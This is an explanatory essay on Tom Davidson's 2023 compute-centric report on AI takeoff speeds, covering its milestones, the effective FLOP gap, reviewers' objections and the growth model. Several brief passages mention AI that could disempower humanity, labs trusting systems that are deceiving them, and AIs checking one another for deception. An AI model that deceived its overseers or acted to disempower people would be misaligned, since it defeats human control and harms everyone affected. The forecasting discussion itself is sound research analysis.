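# Tom Davidson's compute-centric report on AI takeoff speeds (2023) and how it was received

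## What the report set out to measure

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from being economically important to being able to replace human thinking altogether. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median across his simulations was about three years. His own best guess, after allowing for things the simulations leave out, was also three years, though he put a 20% chance on more than ten.

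The length of takeoff matters because, as Davidson points out in the full *Takeoff speeds report*, a fast takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. If the technology has no time to spread, one company or state is more likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

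Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had used "takeoff" differently, to mean the time from human-level AI to AI far above that level. Davidson thought this period would probably last less than a year, and he concentrated on the period before it, where he saw more disagreement. He also didn't think takeoff had to involve a sudden jump. Some people had called gradual takeoff "slow", which Davidson considers a misnomer. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2023) explains this by comparison with Everest, whose face is continuous but still too steep to ski down safely.

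### What Davidson took from Bio Anchors

Davidson's report built on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Open Philanthropy report on "biological anchors", usually known as Bio Anchors. Cotra wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. She began with a guess, spread over a very wide range, at how many FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer) it would take to train such a system using the algorithms of 2020. She based the guess on analogies with biological systems and on trends in machine learning, and gave some probability to no amount being enough. Her model assumes that algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate, which lowers the requirement every year, while the largest training runs grow because hardware gets cheaper and developers spend more. The forecast date is when the largest training run becomes big enough to meet the requirement.

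Davidson kept this structure but described two major changes in the post that introduced his draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. One was to replace Bio Anchors' assumption that algorithms and hardware improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of research spending. Davidson instead used semi-endogenous growth models, which economists use to relate research effort to technical progress. In these models, more research brings more progress, with diminishing returns. Since he expects spending to rise as AI's value becomes obvious, progress speeds up on the approach to AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional).

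The other change is that AI does part of the research before AGI exists. To model this, Davidson estimated how much more training AGI would take than AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks (his best guess was 10,000 times as much) and interpolated between the two. The 20% mark, where the report starts timing takeoff, therefore also helps determine how quickly automation rises with training in the model. According to the summary Open Philanthropy published, these changes and a few smaller ones gave a median year for AGI of 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors, though both used the same distribution of training requirements.

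Davidson published the post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it is dated 23 January 2023. The research institute Epoch AI had implemented the equations in code as the Full Takeoff Model. Its announcement, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where readers can enter their own assumptions and see how the results change. In March the governance research centre GovAI hosted a presentation of the draft, chaired by its acting director, Ben Garfinkel; *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* has the recording. The version on the website of the funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), is dated 27 June 2023.

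### The two milestones

Davidson defines AI as able to "readily" perform a task if it would be profitable for organisations to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and if they could finish within one year once they made it a priority. An AI that could handle a firm's invoices only after the firm had spent three years rebuilding its accounts department would not qualify.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much other work. A plumber does cognitive tasks when he looks at a leak, listens to the pipes, picks a plan and decides from second to second how to use the wrench; only the physical labour is excluded. A task is also smaller than a job, so AI could take over a fifth of the tasks in the economy without taking over any whole job. Alexander paraphrases the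 measure as AI going from 20% of human *jobs* to all of them, which is easier to picture but is a different thing.

To say what percentage of tasks AI can do, one needs to weigh them against each other. Davidson does it by pay, in the *Takeoff speeds report*:

weight of a task = (what everyone earns while doing that task) ÷ (what everyone earns in total)

Each person's contribution to the top line is the time they spend on the task multiplied by their hourly wage. The report uses 2020 wages, so a task keeps its weight even if AI later makes it almost free.

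For AI to *automate* a task, not just perform it, there must also be enough computing power to run the copies that would replace everyone now doing it. If people write a billion emails a day, the AIs have to be able to write more than a billion equally good ones. Davidson uses the term 20%-AI for AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by weight and with enough copies, and he defines takeoff as the period from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. AGI, which may be one system or a collection of narrow ones, differs from 100%-AI only in that a single copy is enough. This difference rarely shifts the results by as much as a year, because in most simulations there is plenty of computing power for running AI by then. It matters more if AGI takes little computing power to train.

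Davidson estimated that 20%-AI would be worth about $10 trillion a year. World GDP was around $100 trillion a year and about half of that pays for human labour, so automating 20% of the labour gives 0.2 × $50 trillion. In Open Philanthropy's summary, he notes that the figure is a bit high because many tasks have a physical component that AI without a body can't do. He also gives reasons it could be too low, since AI is cheap to run, would probably do more of each task than people did, and would speed up investment and technical progress. By the same arithmetic, automating 1% of tasks would be worth $500 billion a year. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson concluded that the AI of the day could readily automate less than 1% of tasks, though he said he didn't know how reliable those estimates were.

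Davidson called the choice of 20% as the starting point "fairly arbitrary". At 5%, a single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to count as the start of takeoff, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Measuring the percentage is a harder problem, since no statistical office publishes it. Davidson conceded that it would be difficult to measure, and that the economy has no fixed list of tasks because new ones keep appearing. One of his reviewers suggested redoing the analysis with wages from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the results depended on the base year. Translation, for instance, may carry an artificially low weight now because machines have already made it cheap.

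### Capability and impact

Both milestones concern what AI *could* do. Davidson calls the speed at which this changes "capabilities takeoff" and distinguishes it from "impact takeoff", the speed at which AI changes the world. He thought impact takeoff probably mattered more, but it was also harder to forecast, because that requires getting the capabilities right and then guessing about regulation, physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into existing businesses.

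If AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend, Davidson weakly expected its impact to lag well behind its capabilities. He allowed about three years for capabilities, but about ten for AI to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. One reason for the lag is that computers and the internet took decades to show up in growth figures. He also expected workers and organisations to try to block AI from replacing them, and people to be slow to hand over decisions even to AI with a strong safety record. For example, he expected resistance to letting AI run the government.

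He was not confident in this, and he gave reasons why the impact might come suddenly. A company that can use its best AI to build a better one has less incentive to sell it, so it may wait until it has a superhuman system and release that all at once. Superhuman AI might also get through the barriers faster, for instance by honestly persuading regulators that it could cure diseases. If AI is *not* aligned, Davidson expected impact takeoff to be the faster of the two, because human choices would no longer limit what AI systems do once those systems could take control. He thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some AI could disempower humanity.

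Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had defined takeoff speed by its economic impact. In a 2018 blog post he called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The measure is the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson labels ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Christiano had guessed the ratios would be about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before they settled slightly below 2, with a better than 20% chance that at least one would exceed 8. Between 1100 and 1913 the ratios were all between 2 and 3, and since then they have all been under 2.

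Anyone can check Christiano's measure against published figures, and it doesn't require picking a start and an end by hand. But output can be a poor guide to what AI is capable of. Physical goods such as houses take more than thought to produce, so going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise GDP by much less than double, and the economic signs may appear long after the dangerous capabilities do. Davidson reported GDP measures too, but he put more trust in his forecasts of capabilities. He acknowledged some risk that his percentages are "made-up concepts" that come out of a growth model and correspond to nothing one can observe. I think that trade-off is defensible for a forecast meant to warn people in time, but it does make the forecast hard to prove wrong.

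### Does "could" do too much work?

A LessWrong commenter found it odd that AI short of AGI would take over practically all AI research, since people would have to trust it enormously. The commenter argued that as AI does more of the work, more of what remains for humans is checking, until the tasks AI still can't do are largely of the form "produce something nobody feels the need to review". The commenter asked whether developers who had overcome that obstacle wouldn't already have automated the research on making AI trustworthy.

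Davidson agreed that the last human tasks might look like this and that lack of trust could delay full automation. But he thought human researchers might make the AIs trustworthy by solving enough of the alignment problem themselves. He also thought a lab might be able to rely on the AIs' work without believing that they were aligned, either by splitting the work into narrow pieces for AIs that make no plans of their own or by having different AIs check each other for signs of deception. He added that he was forecasting AI that *could* readily automate all of AI research, so AI might still count if trust were the only obstacle left.

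Others in the thread were more pessimistic. They thought labs might press on without trusting their AI systems, or might trust systems that were deceiving them. If a careful lab paused for some months to make sure its systems were trustworthy, a more reckless one could pull ahead.

The shorter answer supports the milestone but not the three-year estimate. Part of the simulation's speed comes from AI doing the research itself, and a lab that insisted on human review of every result would get less of that speed. AI that needs this review also may not meet the definition, because "readily" includes "profitably", and output that an expert has to check line by line may not save money.

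In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer raised a similar worry about delays. The reviewer considered scenarios in which AI takes over the work of improving software, and software improves faster and faster until growth is almost vertical. This requires the growth rate to head towards infinity along with the level of technology, which can't happen if every advance needs some minimum time before researchers can use it. If the minimum is three months, this quarter's progress depends on tools that existed last quarter. Those tools were finite, so progress is finite this quarter and in each quarter that follows. Growth can still become very fast, but it can't become infinite on a particular date. The reviewer found it plausible that delays would shrink towards zero near AGI, but wanted Davidson either to argue for this explicitly or to include the delays in the model.

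The model assumes no lag between developing an AI and deploying it. Davidson dealt with this partly by requiring AI at both milestones to be usable within a year, so the minimum adoption lag stays the same throughout. Partly automating a job that quickly is awkward because everything around the job assumes one person with the full context, so AI that can manage it may not be far from AI that can do the whole job. Davidson therefore used a smaller distance between the milestones than he otherwise would have. The reviewer objected to this substitution because, although a smaller distance also shortens takeoff, the path through it may look completely different.

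Davidson relied on judgement for the rest. Lags slow takeoff by delaying the help that early systems give to research, but longer lags for weak AI than for strong AI speed it up. He didn't expect large lags in AI research or chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers to win over. In his personal estimates, he made takeoff about 30% longer to account for lags and other frictions, such as moving people to new work and gathering data. That seems a fair adjustment to the total, given how wide his range already was, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's question about the final months.

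The direction of the effect also depends on the start and end points chosen. If the interval runs from when AI *actually* adds $10 trillion a year to world GDP to when some AI is capable of killing everyone, Davidson expected it to be many years shorter than in the model, and plausibly negative.

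## The distance between partly and fully capable AI

In Davidson's framework, the length of takeoff is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more training AGI needs than AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and the speed is how quickly the largest training run grows. He measures both in "effective compute", which combines the amount of arithmetic in a training run with the quality of the algorithms:

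effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

"Software" here means only the efficiency of the algorithms used for training. If researchers get the same result with half the arithmetic, software has doubled, which counts as much as doing twice the arithmetic. Davidson uses the algorithms of 2020 as his fixed standard. In his example, one FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as ten with those algorithms.

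Effective compute is the product of three factors, so their growth rates add. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and hardware and software at 40% each, so effective compute grows at 110% a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

All this assumes that experts in 2020 could have designed a training run that produced AGI if they had been given enough compute and two to five years to experiment with it. In this framework, better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but no particular discovery is essential. Davidson's median estimate of the compute required with 2020 algorithms is 1e36 FLOP (a 1 followed by 36 zeros). That is ten times the Bio Anchors median for transformative AI, because he thought AGI would be harder. The largest training run at the time had used about 3e24 FLOP. The framework also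 doesn't model training data separately, though data could turn out to be scarcer than chips.

Davidson calls the distance between partly and fully capable AI the "effective FLOP gap" and measures it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. His best guess is 4 OOMs, a 10,000-fold increase from 1e32 to 1e36 FLOP, but he considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

Davidson illustrates the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which AI's abilities are a tide rising over a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic and chess lie low, while art and science are on high ground. In Davidson's version, the area of each piece of land represents what people earned from that task in 2020. The gap is how far the water has to rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it. A few high peaks can therefore make the gap large even if most of the land is low.

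The model derives the whole capability curve from the gap alone. It assumes that each OOM of compute brings more tasks within reach than the last, and that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes half as many OOMs as going from 20% to 100%. Davidson thought the two stretches were about equal, or the earlier one longer. But suppose AGI takes 1e30 FLOP and the gap is 4 OOMs, so that 20% takes 1e26. If the stretches were equal, AI would have reached 1% at 1e22 FLOP, and developers had already used 300 times that much. AI revenues were far too low for this to be true. He kept the earlier stretch shorter so that the model could still represent fairly large gaps.

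### Where the 4 OOMs come from

The gap has an upper limit, because AI that can do 20% of tasks must take more training compute than systems that clearly can't. Davidson thought that even a 300-fold scale-up of the best systems of the day, to about 1e27 FLOP, wouldn't reach 20%. If AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, the gap is less than 1e36 ÷ 1e27 = 1e9, or 9 orders of magnitude.

His summary also gives an upper bound of 7.5 OOMs, derived from 1e36 and the largest run so far, 3e24. But 1e36 ÷ 3e24 is about 3e11, or 11.5 OOMs, and the *Takeoff speeds report* gives 12 for the same calculation. Scott Alexander noticed the discrepancy in his review and took it for an error. The 7.5 may come from another estimate in the full report, where Davidson extrapolates the growth in AI's economic value and finds that 20% would take more than 3e28 FLOP, which is 7.5 OOMs below 1e36. His best guess is well below the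 upper bound in either case.

To estimate the size of the gap, Davidson first looked at how much AI had improved with more training. Counting better algorithms, the training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about 300 times (2.5 OOMs) bigger than GPT-2's, and people who had used both had some sense of how much that increase improved the model. He guessed that going from AI that could do 20% of tasks to AI that could do all of them might take two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs.

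Davidson got a similar number from the spread between tasks. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of future GPT models on a set of language tests, and scores on the easiest test passed 90% about 4 or 5 OOMs before scores on the hardest. Davidson cut this to 3, mainly because newer training methods get more out of each OOM, then added 2 because paid work is much more varied than language tests. Some kinds of training also need much more compute for a model of the same size. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, is about the size of the first GPT model but took around 10,000 times as much compute to train.

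Evidence from brain size suggests a smaller gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimated that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 increases of 10%, which add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If a model ten times larger also learns from ten times as much data, it needs 100 times the training compute, so the gap is 2 OOMs. The estimate assumes the correlation is causal and extends it far beyond the range of human brains ("extrapolating heroically", in the summary's words). It also treats intelligence as a single scale, though Davidson points out that calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

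The difficulty of automating only part of a job also makes the gap smaller. Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, with every job made up of 90 of them. If it's impractical to use AI in a job until it can do 80 of the 90, there is almost no automation for a long time, and then all the jobs become automatable at about the same time.

The last consideration, "horizon length", is how long a model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better. If ten-second exercises were enough to train AI for a fifth of the economy but AGI required month-long exercises, AGI would need more than 100,000 times as much training, a gap of more than 5 OOMs. Davidson gave this little weight because he wasn't sure the concept was useful.

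The full report's estimates differ slightly from the summary's. It gives each consideration a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Gap suggested (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirements for AGI | sets a ceiling | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | lowers the ceiling | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | about 5, at least 3 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | about 5, at least 4 | 3 |
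| Human brain size and IQ | about 2–3 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | about 3 | 2 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller | 4 |

### The reviewer's objections

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* contains the most detailed published criticism of these estimates. The document is unsigned, but the reviewer was very probably David Schneider-Joseph, because it recommends framing the question with Moravec's picture and the *Takeoff speeds report* credits him with that suggestion.

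The reviewer thought that progress within a single domain was the wrong kind of evidence for the distance between the easiest and hardest work, because AI had already gone from below the worst humans to above the best in some domains while barely getting started in others. In Davidson's Go example, going from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world takes 4 to 9 doublings of training, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. But only the very best players can make a living from Go, so most of that range has no economic value. The Go figure also leaves out everything that makes other work harder for AI than Go. Davidson agreed that single domains understate the gap but still gave them a weight of 3.

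The reviewer also objected to averaging the estimates, because several of them are lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 4, then the gap is at least 4, and an average of 3 is wrong. Davidson acknowledges that the brain comparisons come out too low, but a footnote in the full report confirms that a weighted average of an adjusted version of his table helped him settle on 4 OOMs.

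This is a good objection, but the bounds are all rough guesses, so the largest is likely to be too high. The difficulty of automating parts of jobs also suggests a smaller gap. On balance, the correction probably raises the gap to somewhat above 4 OOMs, which would make takeoff slower. If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap also makes AGI arrive sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and helps with the research.

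Another of the reviewer's criticisms concerns effective compute itself. Davidson multiplies hardware by software, as if a better algorithm were worth the same factor at every scale. The reviewer compared two designs for neural networks, the older LSTM and the transformer (the design behind the GPT models), using measurements by Droppo and Elibol (2021). Their errors fall as a power of training compute, with exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The ratio of the exponents is 1.18, and the two designs do equally well at about 3.5e18 FLOP, so they match when:

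LSTM compute ÷ 3.5e18 = (transformer compute ÷ 3.5e18)^1.18

By this formula, a transformer trained with 1e24 FLOP does as well as an LSTM trained with about 10 times as much compute. At 1e36 FLOP, the advantage is about 1,400 times. That is an increase by a factor of (1e12)^0.18, which the reviewer gives as roughly 150, so anyone who measured the advantage at 1e24 FLOP and assumed it would stay constant would underestimate it by that factor. With three such advances before AGI, the combined error would be a factor of several million.

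If that is right, effective compute will grow much faster than the model predicts. But the calculation extends one pair of curves over 12 OOMs that nobody had tested. Davidson knew that some algorithms help only at scale. He gives a made-up example in which one algorithm needs 10 × D^1.2 FLOP to learn from D pieces of data and another needs 1,000 × D^0.8, so the second needs less compute only above 100,000 pieces. So he accepted that his model might underestimate software progress around AGI, because each increase in compute could make a new set of easy improvements possible.

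### More thinking in place of more training

Developers can also get better results from a model they already have by running it for longer on each problem. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on maths problems, where generating 100 solutions and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Using extra thinking time to make up for less training could matter a lot, because training an AI takes far more compute than running it. Davidson assumed that an AGI would need 1e16 FLOP per second to run. Chips that can complete a 1e36 FLOP training run in four months could then run about 10 trillion AGIs. A developer wouldn't need that many AI researchers, so it could do a smaller training run and use the spare compute for thinking time. He suggests, for example, training with 1e34 FLOP and then using enough compute to run 100 billion AGIs to get the output of 1 billion. He thought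 this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more, and that including it made his best-guess date for AGI about five years earlier.

The version the reviewer saw had this trade-off switched off. The reviewer wanted it switched on because the results were very sensitive to it and developers were very likely to use it. Davidson had written that experiments supported trading a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to allow trading almost indefinitely. The reviewer saw no conflict between experiment and theory, and had shared a theoretical model in which the trade-off runs out after about 3 orders of magnitude. Davidson's published summary lists the size of the trade-off among the seven inputs that matter most for takeoff speed.

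Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have since made extra thinking time a common way to improve results. That supports including the trade-off between thinking time and training, but it doesn't show how many orders of magnitude of training compute extra thinking time can replace across all cognitive work.

### Is 1e36 FLOP far too high?

The biggest numerical disagreement was over the training requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had helped Davidson with the report and praised it highly, used a median of 3e29 FLOP, about 3 million times lower than Davidson's. With that figure, Davidson's ceiling drops to 3e29 ÷ 1e27 = 300, or 2.5 OOMs, so a gap of 4 OOMs isn't possible. Davidson accepts this connection in the *Takeoff speeds report*, where he says he would guess a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs if AGI took 1e30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 if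 it took 1e38 or more.

Kokotajlo had earlier changed the settings in Bio Anchors one at a time and found that his main disagreement with Cotra was over the training requirement. He then wrote a post describing five things that developers could build with 12 OOMs more compute, and asked people to debate whether these would amount to AGI. Davidson's median training requirement is about 12 OOMs above the largest training run of 2022, so anyone who expects one of the five to work with less compute than that should choose a lower median.

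In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's draft, another commenter thought this was part of a wider split. The commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy and the average funder expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the median safety researcher did, and guessed that most safety researchers would put the requirement between 1e29 and 1e33 FLOP. Davidson's median is 1,000 times the top of that range. One reply was that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to become safety researchers. Another was that the rest of the world has the opposite bias, since nobody wants to sound like a crackpot.

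None of this was survey evidence, and we can't infer from either bias how much compute AGI needs. A weakness of Davidson's number is that it comes largely from comparisons with biology. The reviewer didn't trust these comparisons either, and wouldn't have been surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections. Davidson acknowledged that his requirements were "high compared to some", and he reran the simulations with a median of about 1e31.

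### A new kind of AI

A more basic objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have long expected a sudden takeoff. They argue that someone might discover, at any level of compute, a kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, the method behind current systems. Estimates of how far today's methods have to go would then be irrelevant. The usual precedent is human evolution, since early humans were not very different from chimpanzees, yet humans later reached the moon.

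Christiano had replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for engineering, so progress was easy once it began to favour that kind of ability. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they should leave less easy progress to be made. Davidson tried to rescue the MIRI argument by imagining that evolution had been selecting for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons and then, by a fluke, humans, who are slow but go on to build rockets. In this case, the leap is in the trait evolution was selecting for. Davidson gave this some weight, but it is one imaginary case, and AI research doesn't work much like evolution.

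Davidson also argued in the *Takeoff speeds report* that Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion doesn't show that the explosion would take days rather than years. Yudkowsky had compared AI to a nuclear reactor, where nothing dramatic happens until each fission sets off, on average, slightly more than one other. At an average of 1.0006, the reaction doubles every two minutes. Davidson thought the analogy showed that a very quick transition was logically possible, but he thought someone still had to explain why AI would have such a threshold.

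Davidson put the chance of a substantial discontinuity around human-level AI at about 6%, defining such a discontinuity as a single jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The research group AI Impacts had found jumps of this size in 20 of the 38 technological trends it examined, or about half. Davidson divided this by four because the group had been looking for jumps. He divided by four again because AGI is so general, because recent AI progress had been continuous, and because a jump needn't come just before AGI. That left about 3%, which he doubled in response to an evolutionary argument about chimpanzees and humans from Nate Soares of MIRI. Only the starting figure comes from historical data. The other steps are guesses, so someone who found Soares's argument more convincing could reasonably reach an estimate several times higher.

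The reviewer was more worried about smaller discoveries. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* gives the example of "chain of thought", in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step. The reviewer considered this a qualitative change that measures of algorithmic efficiency don't capture, and wouldn't have been shocked if another trick like it led to AGI within a few years. The reviewer thought Davidson had probably made the gap too small, and a larger gap on its own would mean a slower takeoff. But the reviewer also saw a good chance that takeoff would come much sooner and go much faster than the model predicted.

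## How AI speeds up its own development

Crossing a gap of 4 OOMs could take a few years or a few decades, depending on how fast effective compute grows. To estimate the speed, Davidson designed the Full Takeoff Model, which simulates the world economy in time steps. At the start of each step, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI then does those tasks if there is enough computing power to run it, and people do the rest. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, their combined work goes into goods and services, hardware research and software research. More output means more money for chips, hardware research means more FLOP per dollar, and software research gets more out of each FLOP. Together these determine the size of the next training run, which lets AI do a few more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

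### Growth from investment alone

Davidson began with a simpler case in which developers train AI only to demonstrate it, so it doesn't help with research. Effective compute then grows only because people spend money on it. He expected spending to speed up at "wake-up", the point at which governments, investors and large companies grasp how much AI could be worth. He thought systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI was still in the tens of billions. In the model, wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, which he calculated to be worth about $3 trillion a year.

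After wake-up, the world's spending on AI computing grows at 22% a year, doubling about every three years. The *Takeoff speeds report* bases this on loose comparisons, such as munitions production in the Second World War (mostly 20% to 45% a year) and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. The largest training run also takes a growing share of the world's chips, up to a limit of about 10%, which could mean using 30% of all chips for four months. Davidson writes in his summary that this share triples every year, but the growth rate he gives, 72% compounded continuously, only doubles it. His estimate of the total speed is consistent with doubling.

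Some of the money goes into research, and Davidson measured the returns as the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research spending (everything spent so far) doubles once. Between 2006 and 2022, the FLOP per dollar of graphics chips grew 28% a year, while cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew 5.4% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending.

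The software figure is much less certain. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown at 52% a year. Research on computer vision had grown at about 20% a year, estimated mainly from the number of people publishing papers. That gives roughly 2.5 doublings of software efficiency per doubling of spending. Davidson cut this to 1.25, following Cotra, because researchers can check their progress quickly on ImageNet but not on an AGI that doesn't exist yet.

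These figures also show how fast research gets harder. If each doubling of cumulative spending brings *r* doublings of performance, each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. That is 14% more effort each time for hardware and 74% more for software.

Davidson expected software research spending to grow at 25% a year after wake-up, and software to grow 1.25 times as fast, or about 31% a year. Hardware would respond more slowly. Growth in annual hardware research spending would rise from about 4% to 17%, which would eventually make FLOP per dollar grow at around 85% a year. But the cumulative total already includes decades of earlier spending and would take about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth, so at first FLOP per dollar would still double only about every three years.

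Adding everything up, the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while its share of the world's chips is rising, and by about 0.4 OOMs a year after that. If the rising share covers 1 of the 4 OOMs, the other sources of growth have to cover 3:

3 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs per year = 7.5 years

Davidson rounds this to 8. A gap of 2 orders of magnitude would take only two or three years, since the rising share would cover half of it. At the extreme, one company might buy most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and train a model 100 times larger than any before it. Scaling up training runs earlier makes such a sudden jump less likely, because it leaves less room for one once AI is very capable.

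In the full model, covering the same 4 OOMs without help from AI takes about 12 years. The model includes complications that the simple calculation ignores. New chips take time to reach the market and then to become a large part of the world's stock, and returns to hardware research shrink as chips approach physical limits. Adding researchers in parallel also carries a penalty, since they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Davidson ranked this penalty third among the inputs that matter most for takeoff speed, after the training requirement and the size of the gap.

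A weakness of the model is that expected profit doesn't affect investment. Spending grows at one assumed rate before wake-up and at another afterwards. Davidson acknowledged that AI companies might keep so little of the value they create that they couldn't raise money for training runs much above about $5 billion, even after wake-up. Takeoff would then be slower than in either calculation.

### What automation adds

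When Davidson lets AI do part of the work, the 12 years fall to about 5. He uses a standard economic model in which output depends on many tasks and a shortage of one can hold back the rest. If all tasks are equally important:

output = [average of (work done on each task)^rho]^(1/rho)

The substitution parameter, rho, sets how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. When rho is negative, the tasks with the least work done on them have the most influence on the total.

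Suppose people start out spread evenly over all the tasks, with one unit of work on each, so that output is 1. AI then takes over a share *x* of the tasks, and everyone moves to the others. Each remaining task now gets 1/(1 − *x*) units of human work. If AI does just as much on each of its own tasks, total output is also 1/(1 − *x*), and this is the least that automation can add. If AI does an unlimited amount, its tasks drop out of the formula, because an infinite number raised to a negative power is zero. Only the human tasks are left:

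maximum output = [(1 − *x*) × (1/(1 − *x*))^rho]^(1/rho) = (1 − *x*)^((1 − rho)/rho)

Davidson's best guess for rho is −0.5, which makes the maximum 1/(1 − *x*)^3. The table compares this with a tighter and a looser bottleneck.

| Share of tasks AI does | Minimum output | Maximum, rho = −1 | Maximum, rho = −0.5 | Maximum, rho = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
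| 75% | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |

The closer rho is to zero, the weaker the bottleneck, and at zero there is no maximum. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander first correctly writes that zero means no bottlenecks, but later mistakenly writes that in the online version of the model, a number close to zero means bottlenecks "completely dominate". A user would have to move rho further below zero to prevent an intelligence explosion by tightening the bottleneck.

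One reader of the draft worried that this reasoning proves too much, because the industrial revolution may have automated 70% or more of the work people did before it. Davidson agreed about the industrial revolution but didn't think it undermined his report. He found that the same kind of model can explain much of the economic growth of the past 150 years by automation. The precedent therefore supports the claim that automation raises output, but it is weaker evidence about the speed, since the earlier machines took generations to spread and never did all the tasks.

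The formula applies to research as well as to goods and services. If AI does half the research tasks, progress at least doubles for a while, although the easy discoveries then run out sooner. This effect multiplies the effect of investment, so if investment doubles the human effort and AI doubles it again, four times as much research gets done. Automation also makes the economy grow faster, which provides more money for chips.

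Davidson estimated when AI would contribute more to growth than rising human investment does. He used a simplified version of his model with rho set to zero, in which AI's contribution to the growth of software research is the share of tasks it does times the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds more than the 25% from human investment once it does over a quarter of the tasks. Hardware research reaches this point at about the same time. Spending on chips reaches it when AI does about 45% of tasks, because in the model machines and buildings account for half of the economy's output and AI can't replace them. Bottlenecks would raise all these thresholds, but AI probably still becomes the main source of faster research fairly early in takeoff, especially since research is easier to automate than most other work. When AI can do 20% of tasks in the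 economy, it might already be doing 40% of those in AI research.

Physical equipment still limits what AI can achieve. Davidson's "wild guess" was that an unlimited number of AGIs with no extra equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. He gave research the higher figure because he could imagine billions of brilliant, very fast minds transforming it, but not raising the output of existing factories nearly as much. In software research, the equipment is the computing power used for experiments, and whether it would limit AI progress became the main dispute about the model's last stage.

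### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson expected superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically every cognitive task) within a year of AGI, mainly because so many AGIs could work on software.

The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a rough estimate. About 20,000 good researchers were working on AI software, and software was doubling every two years or so, which makes 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. Davidson assumed that this would be 100 times higher by the time of AGI, or 4 million researcher-years, because the easier discoveries would be gone. Then suppose developers train AGI with 1e32 FLOP over four months. Their chips must do about 1e25 FLOP per second. If they use a tenth of this capacity for software research, and each AGI needs 1e16 FLOP per second, they can run:

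0.1 × 1e25 ÷ 1e16 = 100 million AGIs

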